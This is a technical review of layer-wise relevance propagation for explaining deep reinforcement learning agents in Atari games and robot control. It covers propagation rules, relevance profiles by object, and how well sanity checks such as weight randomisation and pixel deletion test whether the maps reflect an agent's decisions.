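Suppose the state value S is 2 and the centred advantage is 0.4, so the action value is 2.4. Each branch receives relevance equal to its contribution, 2.0 for the state value and 0.4 for the advantage. Five-sixths of the relevance therefore goes to the state-value branch, which doesn't affect the agent's choice of action, and the combined map mostly explains how well the game is going. Huber, Schiller and André colour the two shares red and green so that a viewer can look at the advantage part separately.

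Now suppose S is −2 and the centred advantage is still 0.4, so the action value is −1.6. Since S⁺ is zero, the advantage branch gets the full −1.6, even though it raised the action value by 0.4. The z-plus rule in the layers below multiplies this by positive fractions, so the total stays correct but inputs that supported the action get misleading negative relevance. The basic rule would avoid this by giving −2.0 to the state-value branch and 0.4 to the advantage branch, but the map would then mix positive and negative relevance, which the three researchers wanted to avoid.

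If both parts are negative, they pass back no relevance, on the grounds that neither supports the action. This can't happen to the action with the highest value, because its lead over the average is never negative. It can happen when the agent makes a random move or when someone asks about an action the agent rejected.

How often the sign problem occurs should depend on the game. Scores in Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman only go up, so S should rarely be negative. In Pong, the agent loses a point whenever it misses the ball, so S should be negative more often.

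The formula also leaves out why other actions are worse. Suppose the advantage branch outputs −0.2 for "up" and −1.0 for "down". The mean is −0.6, so "up" has a centred advantage of 0.4, which is positive because the output for "down" is lower. But relevance continues only through the output for "up", so none passes through the output for "down" to whatever made it a bad move.

### The argmax rule

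Huber, Schiller and André also wanted maps that people without a background in machine learning could read. Citing evidence that people prefer explanations with a few selected causes, they replaced z-plus with an argmax rule in the convolutional layers. Under this rule, a neuron passes all its relevance to the one input with the largest contribution, so relevance is still conserved.

In the small network, using the argmax rule between the hidden units and the inputs assigns relevance of 1.5 to the ball, 0.3 to the paddle and none to the background. The z-plus values were 1.50, 0.27 and 0.03, so the change is slight. It is much larger in an Atari network, where a neuron in the second or third convolutional layer has more than 500 inputs and z-plus can spread relevance over all those that contribute positively.

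They kept z-plus in the fully connected layers and for the final step from the first convolutional layer to the pixels. Using argmax there left only a few isolated pixels, while z-plus filled in detail within the areas argmax had selected.

They trained dueling agents on three games and compared the two kinds of map by eye, showing one screen from each game:

- **Enduro:** The z-plus map highlighted the other cars and the edge of the road. The argmax map highlighted only the cars in the area ahead of the player, the same area that stood out in Wang and colleagues' gradient map of the advantage.
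- **Space Invaders:** The z-plus map highlighted most of the aliens and all the obstacles that shield the player. The argmax map highlighted only aliens on the outside of the formation, which are the ones the agent can hit.
- **Ms. Pacman:** The z-plus map covered much of the maze, while the argmax map concentrated on the area around the player.

The argmax maps are more selective, but some of this is guaranteed, because the rule discards every contribution except the largest. The discarded regions may still be important. From the Space Invaders map, the researchers suggested that the agent ignores the obstacles and that a good strategy may not need them, but the z-plus map highlighted those obstacles in the same frame. Removing the obstacles and watching the agent play would test the suggestion better.

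A simpler way to get a selective map is to show only the highest z-plus values. Showing the top 42 values gave a result similar to argmax in Space Invaders, but lost the player's position in Ms. Pacman. A threshold that suits one game may not suit another, and cutting off values breaks conservation.

The argmax rule is unstable when two contributions are close. If they are 0.50 and 0.49, the first gets all the relevance. Raising the second by 0.02 transfers everything to it, whereas under z-plus the first input's share would fall by only about one percentage point. The final map may change little if the two inputs cover neighbouring parts of the screen, but they may not be neighbours.

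The choice of starting quantity may make little visible difference to these maps. In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) replaced the learned weights of a Pacman agent with random ones, layer by layer, and concluded that the argmax maps do not sufficiently reflect the fully connected layers and so do not discriminate between outputs. A dueling network separates state value from advantage, and one action from another, in those layers. The choice still matters for evaluation, since Huber, Limmer and André found that how well perturbation methods perform depends on whether the test measures state value or advantage.

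### Negative inputs and torques

A robot's policy network outputs the action itself, so zero can be a sensible reference. Beylier and colleagues use it for their simulated arm, whose muscle commands range from −1 to 1. A command of 0 leaves a muscle's activation unchanged, a positive command raises it, and a negative command lowers it. These signs make it harder to start relevance propagation from motor commands.

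Kim and Choi use a common form of z-plus that keeps positive weights and drops negative ones. When no input is negative, this is the same as keeping positive contributions, but joint angles and velocities are often negative. Suppose a neuron has three inputs:

- a camera feature of 0.6 with a weight of 2, which contributes 1.2
- a joint angle of −0.5 with a weight of 2, which contributes −1.0
- a joint velocity of −0.4 with a weight of −1, which contributes 0.4

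The z-plus rule drops the velocity because its weight is negative, even though the velocity helped activate the neuron. The other two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a sum of 0.2, so the camera feature gets six times the neuron's relevance and the joint angle gets minus five times. Z-plus normally prevents such cancellation. Its derivation also fails, because the root point it relies on may not exist when inputs are negative.

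Kim and Choi fix this by flipping the sign of every negative input and the signs of its weights, which leaves the products and the neuron's output unchanged. The joint angle becomes 0.5 with a weight of −2, and the velocity becomes 0.4 with a weight of 1. Keeping the positive weights now selects the positive contributions again, 1.2 and 0.4, so the camera feature gets 75% of the relevance and the velocity 25%.

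Relevance from negative outputs can also cancel relevance from positive ones. Suppose a hidden unit with an activation of 1 has weights of 2 and −2 to two motors, and nothing else drives them. It produces torques of 2 and −2, but the relevance it receives from the two motors adds up to zero, as if it had no effect. Kim and Choi flip the signs of all the weights leading to a negative torque, so that relevance starts from the torque's absolute value. The hidden unit then receives 2 from each motor, for a total of 4.

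The corrected map shows what determines how hard the motors push, but not in which direction. It also omits anything that weakened the push, because the z-plus rule excludes opposing contributions. The α = 2, β = 1 rule that Beylier and colleagues use for their arm includes them, but can exaggerate them.

Neither approach explains a torque of zero very well, although why one motor applies no torque can be as interesting as why another does. Strong opposing signals may have cancelled out at the motor, but there is no output left to divide.

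### Weighting torques by the movement they cause

A seven-jointed arm has seven torques and therefore seven relevance maps for each time step. Adding the maps together would treat all the motors alike, even though the same torque at the shoulder and at the wrist can move the end-effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm) by very different distances.

Kim and Choi use a model of the arm to calculate how far the end-effector would move if each joint's torque acted alone. If torque τⱼ would move it by Δpⱼ, that joint's map gets a weight αⱼ proportional to Δpⱼ/τⱼ. The final map is the weighted sum of the joints' maps. Without a model of the arm, they set every weight to 1, which assumes that equal torques turn the joints through equal angles.

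For example, suppose the shoulder and wrist each apply a torque of 2, which would move the end-effector by 4 cm and 0.5 cm respectively. Before weighting, each joint's map adds up to 2. Weights of 2 and 0.25 change the totals to 4 and 0.5, the distances in centimetres, so the starting quantity is now the end-effector's movement instead of torque.

This is usually closer to what people want to know about a robot arm, but adding distances ignores the direction of each movement. If the shoulder would move the gripper 3 cm left and the elbow would move it 3 cm right, the gripper might stay where it is, but the map would still divide up 6 cm of movement. Distance can also be a poor measure of a joint's importance. In one of Kim and Choi's tasks, the robot has to insert a peg into a hole, and a small turn of the wrist could be essential for lining up the peg while barely moving the end-effector.

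Kim and Choi compared their corrected z-plus maps with two other attribution methods. All three produced broadly similar results for how much the robots relied on camera images, joint positions and velocities, and how that reliance shifted during a movement. This agreement makes it less likely that the results are due to one propagation rule, but the comparison doesn't test the torque weights, because all three methods use them.

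## What relevance maps have shown about trained agents

A relevance map explains one output at one moment. To find out what an agent has learned, researchers add up the relevance within each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average the totals over many observations. They can then repeat the measurement during training or compare agents that learned in different ways.

### Breakout agents during training

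Lapuschkin and colleagues followed agents as they learned Breakout with DQN (deep Q-network), the value-based method of Mnih and colleagues. They trained six networks and saved each one 200 times, once per epoch of 100,000 updates. They then took 500 frames from a fully trained network's play and made relevance maps of those frames for every saved network. Because the frames stayed the same, any change in the maps had to come from the networks.

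To compare objects of different sizes, they measured relevance per pixel:

Relative relevance = (object's relevance / total relevance) × (frame's area / object's area)

An object that covers 0.5% of the frame and holds 5% of the relevance scores 10. An average region scores 1.

The ball gained relevance first, before the agents could play passably. The paddle followed a few epochs later. From about the 40th epoch to the 80th, relevance also rose on the tunnel, the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this order to how long each object takes to affect the score. The ball's path directly signals a point or a lost ball, whereas a tunnel raises the score only many steps later.

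The tunnel result is the hardest to interpret. Tunnel pixels are black, so they receive relevance only through the w-squared rule in the lowest layer. Each filter in that layer covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, so bricks beside the tunnel may account for some of its relevance. The rise in tunnel relevance during training still reflects a real change in the networks, but it doesn't prove that they aim for tunnels. Atrey and colleagues' experiments with mirrored screens cast doubt on the same inference from another kind of saliency map.

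The tunnel may also matter more to the agent's prospects than to its next move. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a trained network's action values are nearly equal for most of the game and spread apart when a falling ball reaches the height where the paddle has to react. The rest of the time, a map of the chosen action mostly explains the network's estimate of how well the game is going. A tunnel improves the agent's prospects whichever way the paddle moves. The perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues fit this reading. Their Breakout agents had separate outputs for the policy and the state value. During training, the corner with the tunnel became important for the state value, while the ball and paddle became important for the policy.

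Gradient maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues' networks did not highlight the tunnel, and they highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself. The researchers treat this as evidence in favour of LRP, but a gradient map shows where a change to the image would alter the action value most, and that could reasonably be next to the ball.

### Network depth and replay memory

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other network designs. A network with two convolutional layers instead of three took about five epochs longer to focus on the ball and paddle, but eventually put more relevance on the tunnel. Another network, with three convolutional layers but only one fully connected layer, focused on the ball and paddle very early but never on the tunnel, and it returned the ball only three times out of four. This suggests that the convolutional layers detect the objects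 and the fully connected layers determine the response to them.

They also varied the size of the replay memory, a store of past moves and their results from which DQN draws its training examples. When the memory held 50,000 moves, relevance shifted to the tunnel early and gradually, but relevance there stayed fairly low. The shift came later and more abruptly with a memory of five million moves, and the tunnel received more relevance than in the other agents. This is probably because a large memory stays full of poorly played early games for a long time, while a small one holds too few well-played games to teach the strategy properly.

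### A Pinball trick and a stalled game

Relevance maps can also draw attention to strange behaviour. Lapuschkin and colleagues' agent for Video Pinball scored better than humans, but its maps showed almost no relevance on the flippers. The researchers looked at the games and saw that the agent steered the ball entirely by nudging the table. It first sent the ball through a pipe on the right four times, which earns an extra ball. Meanwhile, relevance also fell on the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, relevance moved to a pipe on the left, and the agent bounced the ball through it indefinitely.

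The agent had found how much nudging the Atari pinball game tolerates. A real machine would soon have registered a tilt and ended the ball. In this case the agent's behaviour supports the relevance map, because anyone can check that the agent doesn't use the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the maps made this clear from a single game, whereas an observer without them would have had to watch many more.

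Their Breakout agent got stuck if it lost the ball late in the game while its paddle was at the right-hand edge. The paddle couldn't go any further, so the screen stayed the same and the network kept choosing to move right. Only a random press of the fire button could restart play. Relevance on the paddle had peaked about ten steps earlier, as the agent tried to reach the ball, and was close to its minimum once the game stalled. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the agent had seen too few nearly cleared screens in training. The map is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, since low relevance on the paddle doesn't show why the network failed to press fire.

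### Profiles of relevance by object

Beylier and colleagues turned this kind of measurement into a general procedure. For each agent, they calculate a profile that shows how much relevance each object receives:

1. Choose 50 observations in which all the objects are visible and none overlap, and label which inputs belong to which object.
2. For each observation, make the separate maps described earlier, one for each of the neurons that together hold 90% of the last hidden layer's relevance.
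3. Add up the relevance within each object, weight it by the neuron's own relevance, and sum over the neurons.
4. Average the results over the 50 observations.

In symbols, the profile value of object o is

h(o) = (1/50) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where x is an observation, Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the part of that neuron's map that falls on the object. Suppose two neurons remain, with relevances of 1.2 and 0.6. The first sends 0.5 of its map to the ball and 0.1 to the bricks, and the second sends 0.2 to the ball and 0.7 to the bricks. For this observation, the ball gets 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.72, and the bricks get 1.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54.

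Unlike Lapuschkin and colleagues' measure, the profile doesn't divide an object's relevance by its area. The bricks in Breakout cover far more pixels than the ball, so they can collect a lot of relevance even if no single brick has much. Comparing the bricks' share between two agents is therefore safer than comparing the bricks' share with the ball's in one agent. The profile also depends on which objects the researcher labels, and it can't represent relations such as the distance between the ball and the paddle.

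Beylier and colleagues tested how much the settings matter by varying the number of observations from 5 to 200 and the threshold from 10% to 100%. The number of observations changed the exact values, but the overall pattern held even with few observations.

### Bricks and learning algorithms

The first case study compared four learning algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, with ten agents for each algorithm on each game. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, are value-based. QR-DQN predicts the distribution of possible returns rather than only their average. The other two, A2C and PPO, train a policy alongside an estimate of the state value. All the agents had the same network architecture up to the last hidden layer.

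In Breakout, the four algorithms started out alike. Relevance moved away from the bricks and the score display and towards the ball and paddle, and it did so before the agents' scores improved much. Later the algorithms diverged:

| Algorithm | Relevance on bricks | Final score | Relative change in score with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 60% | about 200 | close to −1 |
| QR-DQN | about 60% | about 400 | close to −1 |
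| A2C | about 20% | about 400 | about 0 |
| PPO | about 20% | about 400 | about 0 |

The last column comes from a test in which Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and had each agent play ten games. They calculated the change as (new score − normal score) / normal score, so an agent that drops from 400 to 20 gets −0.95. Recolouring the bricks drastically lowered the scores of DQN and QR-DQN but barely affected those of A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and a wall, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, and no algorithm's score fell measurably.

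QR-DQN scored as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, but its relevance profile indicated a weakness that its score did not show.

The recolouring tests how robust the agents are. It doesn't measure the stability of their relevance maps, because it compares scores and because the new colours were a large enough change to stop two of the algorithms from playing properly.

The algorithms are also hard to compare directly because relevance may not start from the same quantity in each. For DQN and QR-DQN, it starts from estimates of future reward, and the remaining bricks are a good indication of how many points are still available. The outputs of A2C and PPO include a policy, for which the bricks may matter less. Some of the gap between 60% and 20% could therefore come from the starting quantity. That can't explain the whole gap, though, because recolouring the bricks severely worsened the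 value-based agents' play.

Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to replay memory, which DQN and QR-DQN use and the other two don't. This fits Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding that memory size affects how much relevance the tunnel gets.

The algorithms also had distinct profiles in the other three games. Beylier and colleagues measured the separation with a statistic that is 0 if agents trained by the same algorithm are no more alike than agents trained by different ones, and 1 if the groups are completely separate. The statistic ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pacman.

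They then repeated the Breakout and Space Invaders analyses on five agents per algorithm, using three other saliency methods: plain gradients, perturbation, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input. In Breakout, all three confirmed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. But the shares differed, and for A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did. The ranking of the algorithms is therefore better supported than the figures of 60% and 20%.

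*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025), a smaller comparison of algorithms, gives much weaker evidence. Pandev trained five kinds of agent for a million steps each on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Three of them received extra reward for curiosity, for example when they reached situations they couldn't predict well. Pandev made maps at five points in training with LRP and with Grad-CAM, a coarser method based on gradients in the convolutional layers. The Grad-CAM maps of one curious agent came to highlight platform edges and collectible items, and covered 37.6% of the screen, compared with 28.1% for DQN.

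Those percentages don't measure the LRP maps, which appear only as pictures. Pandev also describes DQN's maps as diffuse even though they had the lowest coverage. DQN's reward stayed low throughout, so its maps may reflect a failure to learn the game more than a lack of curiosity. Pandev did not alter the game to check whether the highlighted regions mattered.

### Pong with two balls

For their second case study, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong and trained A2C agents on them. The first was ordinary Pong. The second added another ball that was worth no points. In the third, the agent gained a point each time it returned the extra ball and lost a point each time it missed.

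Ten agents per version were tracked during training. In every version, relevance was at first highest on the score displays, then on the balls, then on the opponent's paddle, and only late in training on the agent's own paddle. That last shift coincided with a rise in the agent's score.

By the end of training, the relevance profiles of the 50 agents trained on each version reflected that version's rewards. When the second ball was worthless, most relevance fell on the original ball, but some still fell on the second. When the second ball earned points, it got more relevance than the original. This makes sense because the agent could score with the second ball just by returning it, but had to beat its opponent to score with the original.

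The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with more relevance, which one could have predicted from the rewards alone. The more informative result is that agents trained with the worthless ball still sometimes went for it, as the leftover relevance suggested. New agents trained with the balls' colours swapped showed the same pattern, and the three other saliency methods showed the same preferences, though less distinctly.

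An earlier version of this work, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), also recorded which combinations of objects each important neuron responded to in 150 frames. In trained agents, these neurons typically responded to the balls alone, or to the balls together with one of the two paddles. A profile of single objects would miss these pairings, which give a first hint of how the network relates one object to another.

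### Vision and body sense in robots

In one task from Beylier and colleagues' third case study, their simulated arm uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Early in training, when most of the reward came from reaching for the joystick, the relevance of proprioception (the arm's readings of its own joints and muscles) increased. Relevance shifted to vision once the reward depended on parking the car.

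In the other task, a screen showed a colour and the arm had to press the matching button. The agents' proprioceptive inputs received more relevance than their visual inputs. The buttons were always in the same place, so an agent could learn their positions and look only at the screen.

To test this, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with buttons that moved by 10 cm at random and ten with fixed buttons. The relevance maps assigned significantly more relevance to the buttons for the agents trained with moving ones (p = 0.009). But those agents learned the task badly, averaging a score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the others, so the two groups differed in more than their use of vision. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive. A more direct check would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and see whether they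 pressed the empty spot.

Kim and Choi measured a similar division in their robot arms using their corrected z-plus rule. The camera image received about 20% of the relevance when a simulated arm reached for a target, 60% when it inserted a peg, and 30% when it opened a door. It received about 35% when a real Baxter robot reached for a target. Most of the remaining relevance went to the joint positions and, where available, the end-effector position.

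The image's share of the relevance was highest at the start of each movement and then fell. Kim and Choi attribute this to the joints starting in similar positions wherever the target is, which means the network can determine the direction only from the image. As the arm gets closer to the target, its position becomes enough to identify which trained trajectory it is following. This may be specific to networks trained, as these were, by guided policy search.

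Some relevance also fell on parts of the image with no obvious connection to the task, such as a spot on top of the desk. In the door task, such spots had the most relevance, yet the robot still opened the door. Kim and Choi conclude that a robot can succeed without looking at the features people consider relevant. The maps could instead be wrong, but Kim and Choi did not test this by covering up those spots.

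### Walking robots with missing parts

*Explainability of deep reinforcement learning algorithms in robotic domains* (Taghian, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) uses LRP to show which parts of a robot matter to its policy, partly to judge whether the robot could recover from a fault. The policy is a graph network, which represents the robot's parts as connected nodes instead of one long list of numbers, so each part gets its own relevance score.

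An earlier thesis, *Representation Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms in Robotic Environments* (Taghian Jazi, 2022), applies the method to two simulated robots that learn to run forward, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Taghian Jazi trained ten policies per robot, propagated each torque separately back to the body parts, and averaged the relevance over 20 episodes per policy. To check the scores, he either hid a part's sensor readings or blocked a joint so that it couldn't apply torque, and then trained new agents with that fault in place. If the scores are right, losing a part with a higher score should hurt performance more.

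The relevance scores for sensor readings were a fairly good guide to how much hiding those readings hurt performance. The torso scored highest in both robots. Hiding it caused a large drop in HalfCheetah's performance and prevented Walker2D from learning at all. HalfCheetah's back thigh also scored high, and hiding it seriously hurt performance. However, HalfCheetah's front foot scored higher than its effect justified, and Walker2D's lower left leg scored low although hiding it did as much harm as hiding higher-scoring parts.

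The joint scores were less reliable. Blocking either of Walker2D's feet, which had the highest scores, hurt performance as expected. But the left thigh joint also had a high score, and agents trained with that joint blocked did better than agents with a fully working body. Taghian Jazi concludes that LRP can give the wrong score to a joint that isn't needed for a good policy.

The check may partly explain the mismatch. The new agents learned from scratch with the fault, so their performance shows whether a robot can learn to run without the part. The original policy may have relied on the left thigh even though a different policy can do better without it. Taghian Jazi also used ordinary fully connected networks for the new agents instead of graph networks, to show that the scores don't depend on the type of network. The maps and the performance figures therefore come from different policies.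 Blocking the thigh in the original policy, without retraining, would test that policy's map more directly.

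## Testing whether a relevance map reflects the agent's decision

A map can be very stable without depending on the network, for example if it only outlines edges. Stability is therefore only worth measuring once there is evidence that a method's maps depend on what the agent has learned and on which action it is choosing.

A relevance map can agree with human judgement without reflecting the agent's decision. Puri and colleagues compared their chess maps with the pieces that human experts had marked as important. Huber and colleagues, in their benchmark of perturbation methods, object that this comparison measures whether a map matches human reasoning, which may not be the agent's. More direct tests randomise the network's weights, delete or reveal pixels, or change the game itself.

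### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The researcher takes a trained network and a map of one of its outputs, replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, makes a new map and measures how similar it is to the original. The researcher then does the same for each layer below in turn, keeping the earlier replacements, until no learned weights are left. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on the weights that were replaced.

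*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) applied the randomisation test to LRP and related methods on image classifiers. The z-plus maps stayed almost the same even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. The paper also compared the intact network's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the z-plus maps scored very close to 1, while methods that passed the randomisation test scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

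### Why z-plus maps converge

Sixt and colleagues explain that the z-plus rule passes on only positive fractions of relevance. Each layer therefore mixes the relevance it receives, and repeated mixing removes the differences between starting points.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 80% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 20% to the second, while the second passes 30% to the first neuron below and 70% to the second. The map for "left" starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and the map for "right" starts with all of it on the second.

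| Layers passed | Relevance for "left" | Relevance for "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.53, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.58, 0.42 |

The gap between the two maps halves at every layer, and both approach 0.6 and 0.4. In matrix form, each layer multiplies the relevance by

Z = [0.8 0.3; 0.2 0.7]

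where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying Z by itself many times gives a matrix whose columns are both (0.6, 0.4). Such a matrix has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector c. It can be written as C = cγᵀ, so for any starting relevance v,

Cv = c(γᵀv)

The term in brackets is a single number, so the choice of action can scale the map's values or flip their sign, but it can't change the map's pattern. Researchers usually rescale maps for display, which removes the difference in scale.

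In a real network, the fractions differ from layer to layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices still converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal, meaning that no two neurons send their relevance to entirely separate places. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. The product converges more slowly for convolutional layers because each neuron connects only to a small patch of the layer below.

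The theorem concerns an infinite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how quickly real networks converge. They started from pairs of random relevance vectors and compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors have the same pattern. In a classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median similarity under z-plus exceeded 0.999999. The standard Atari network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, so it may be deep enough for the problem to arise. However, the researchers calculated the similarity separately at each position in the image, so two maps could still differ in how much relevance each part of the screen receives.

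Negative relevance can prevent convergence. If the first neuron passed on 150% and −50% of its relevance and the second passed on −50% and 150%, the gap between the maps would double at each layer. The basic rule allows this, and its maps don't converge, but they are as noisy as the gradient maps they are equivalent to. The alpha-beta rule also includes negative contributions, but Sixt and colleagues found that its maps converged at the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. At much higher settings, the maps sometimes didn't converge, but they were noisy.

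Sixt and colleagues argue that subtracting the map for the other classes, as Gu and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem either. The subtraction shows the small difference between two nearly identical maps, but the layers that produced them still mix relevance.

These measurements come from image classifiers, but they bear on the Atari studies by Lapuschkin and colleagues and by Beylier and colleagues, which used z-plus in every layer above the first. The maps in those studies could still show which objects the lower layers had learned to detect and how this changed during training, but they are weaker evidence about why an agent preferred one action to another.

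### The check on the argmax rule

Huber used 1,000 successive game states from a Pacman agent to test the argmax rule, which Sixt and colleagues had not tested. Under this rule, a neuron in a convolutional layer passes all its relevance to its largest contributor. Huber measured similarity by comparing the maps' pixel rankings, local structure and edge directions. Because randomising a layer can reverse a map's sign without changing its pattern, he also compared each original map with an inverted copy and kept the higher score.

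Randomising more layers changed the maps, so the maps depend on the learned weights. But they depend too little on the fully connected layers to distinguish between actions.

This is expected from how the rule works. For a given frame, relevance from each neuron in the last convolutional layer follows a fixed path down through the convolutional layers, because the largest contributor at each step is the same whichever action the map explains. The action affects only how much relevance enters each path, and the z-plus rule has mixed that relevance in the fully connected layers before it gets there.

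This is the most direct evidence on whether LRP maps reflect a game-playing agent's choice of action, and it is unfavourable, though it covers only one game and one variant of LRP. Huber also notes that methods that do distinguish between outputs often have other drawbacks, such as noisy maps.

### What randomisation can and can't establish

A method can pass the randomisation test and still be useless. Huber and colleagues compared pairs of maps made of random numbers and found an average similarity below 0.04 on all three measures, so a method that generated a new random map every time would get an almost perfect result.

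Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They also point out that the lower layers keep their learned weights while the upper ones become random. A channel that was strongly active before randomization stays so, and will probably still contribute a lot to the output. Even a faithful map should therefore partly resemble the original. They conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

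*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the test. The first averages each map over noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, so that a method gains less from producing noisy maps. The second measures how much more complex the map becomes once the whole network is random, which requires no similarity score.

Similarity scores can mislead. Huber's argmax maps scored fairly high on local structure partly because most of their pixels were zero both before and after randomisation. LIME scores whole segments of the image. Its maps scored high on edge direction in the benchmark by Huber and colleagues, probably because the segments have the same outlines whatever the network's weights are.

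These objections weaken the case against z-plus but don't remove it. The rank-one argument describes how relevance passes through a trained network, so it doesn't rely on randomisation. Comparing the maps of two outputs of the same network doesn't rely on it either, and for an agent this is easier than a randomisation test because every frame already comes with several possible actions.

A programming error led to an unplanned test of a different method, guided backpropagation, in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020). This gradient method discards negative signals during the backward pass. It fails the randomisation test on image classifiers, and critics have compared it to an edge detector. One of the study's agents for the submarine game Seaquest was scoring over 3,000 points, so nothing seemed wrong. But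 its maps showed strong, chaotic gradients in the state-value branch, which helped the researchers find two mistakes in how they had connected that branch.

Rosynski and colleagues take their results as evidence that the edge-detector criticism does not hold for agents. The maps clearly responded to something in the network, but this is less than the critics were asking for, because a map can reveal a broken branch and still look the same for every action.

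### Deleting pixels while the agent plays

Researchers can run the usual deletion test on an agent by removing the pixels the map scores as most relevant and measuring how far the agent's game score falls.

Helmboldt (2022), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for LRP and seven other variants on Breakout. He trained two agents with the same network design. The stronger one averaged 380 points and the weaker one 38, because only the stronger one received a signal during training that losing a life was an ending. At each time step, the test worked as follows:

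1. The agent chose an action from the intact frames, and the method made a map of that choice.
2. Helmboldt turned a set percentage of the highest-scoring pixels black.
3. The agent chose again from the altered frames, and the game carried out this second choice.

He ran one full game at each deletion percentage between 0 and 10, and recorded the percentage at which the agent's performance first fell to 5% of normal. For the stronger agent, 5% of normal is about the level of random play.

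| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb segments | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| LIME, Quickshift segments | not reached | 1.4% |
| Grad-CAM | not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | not reached | not reached |

(RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the results. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a gradient map. The two LIME variants divide the image into segments in different ways.)

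LRP ranked first for both agents. For the stronger one, deleting about 35 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame pushed performance below the threshold, and it stayed there when Helmboldt deleted more. Those 35 pixels included the whole ball and a few pixels of the paddle. The weaker agent's result is less reliable because its performance swung between 0% and 35% of normal as Helmboldt deleted more pixels, and 0.3% happened to be one of the low points.

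This is good evidence that LRP locates the ball precisely and that the agent needs the ball, but weaker evidence that LRP explains the agent's decisions. A simple program that found the ball by its shape and marked it in every frame would do just as well on the deletion test without using the network. Randomisation complements deletion because it would show that such a program's maps don't depend on the network.

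The result also applies to only one form of LRP. Helmboldt used the epsilon rule with ε set to a billionth, which makes it almost identical to the basic rule. In the first layer he treated every pixel as having the value 1, so black pixels could receive relevance. The z-plus and argmax maps in the other Atari studies could have done better or worse. A method can also do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) sets out a theory of why z-plus maps are reliable when judged by covering parts of the image, but change little when the network's weights are randomised.

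The perturbation methods, LIME and RISE, highlighted areas that LRP's top pixels missed. Deleting the pixels they ranked highest mostly removed bricks and left the ball and paddle visible, but the stronger agent still collapsed after losing 1.4% of its pixels. The agent may have relied on the bricks, as the DQN agents in Beylier and colleagues' recolouring experiment did. Or it may have failed because it had never seen a wall with black gaps in unusual places during training. The deletion test can't distinguish between these explanations. Helmboldt recommends using LRP and RISE together because they identify different parts of the screen.

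Turning pixels black has a further drawback in a game with a black background, because it doesn't change pixels that are already black. SmoothGrad's maps often highlighted the empty area below the bricks, so the agent kept playing after the deletion. The test counts this against SmoothGrad, but it would also count against a correct map that highlighted black pixels. The tunnel in Breakout is black too, so the test could not check the relevance that Lapuschkin and colleagues found there. Filling the tunnel with bricks would be a better check.

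### Revealing pixels, and what to measure

Huber and colleagues ran the test in reverse, inserting pixels instead of deleting them. They started with every pixel in a frame hidden, then revealed 84 at a time, highest-ranked first. If the ranking is good, the network's output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They chose insertion because deletion is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

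They tested five perturbation methods, but not LRP, on 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. Their main finding still matters for LRP because it concerns what the test should measure. They ran each test twice to separate the two parts of an action value. One run measured the action value, as an indicator of state value, and the other measured the action's lead over the average action.

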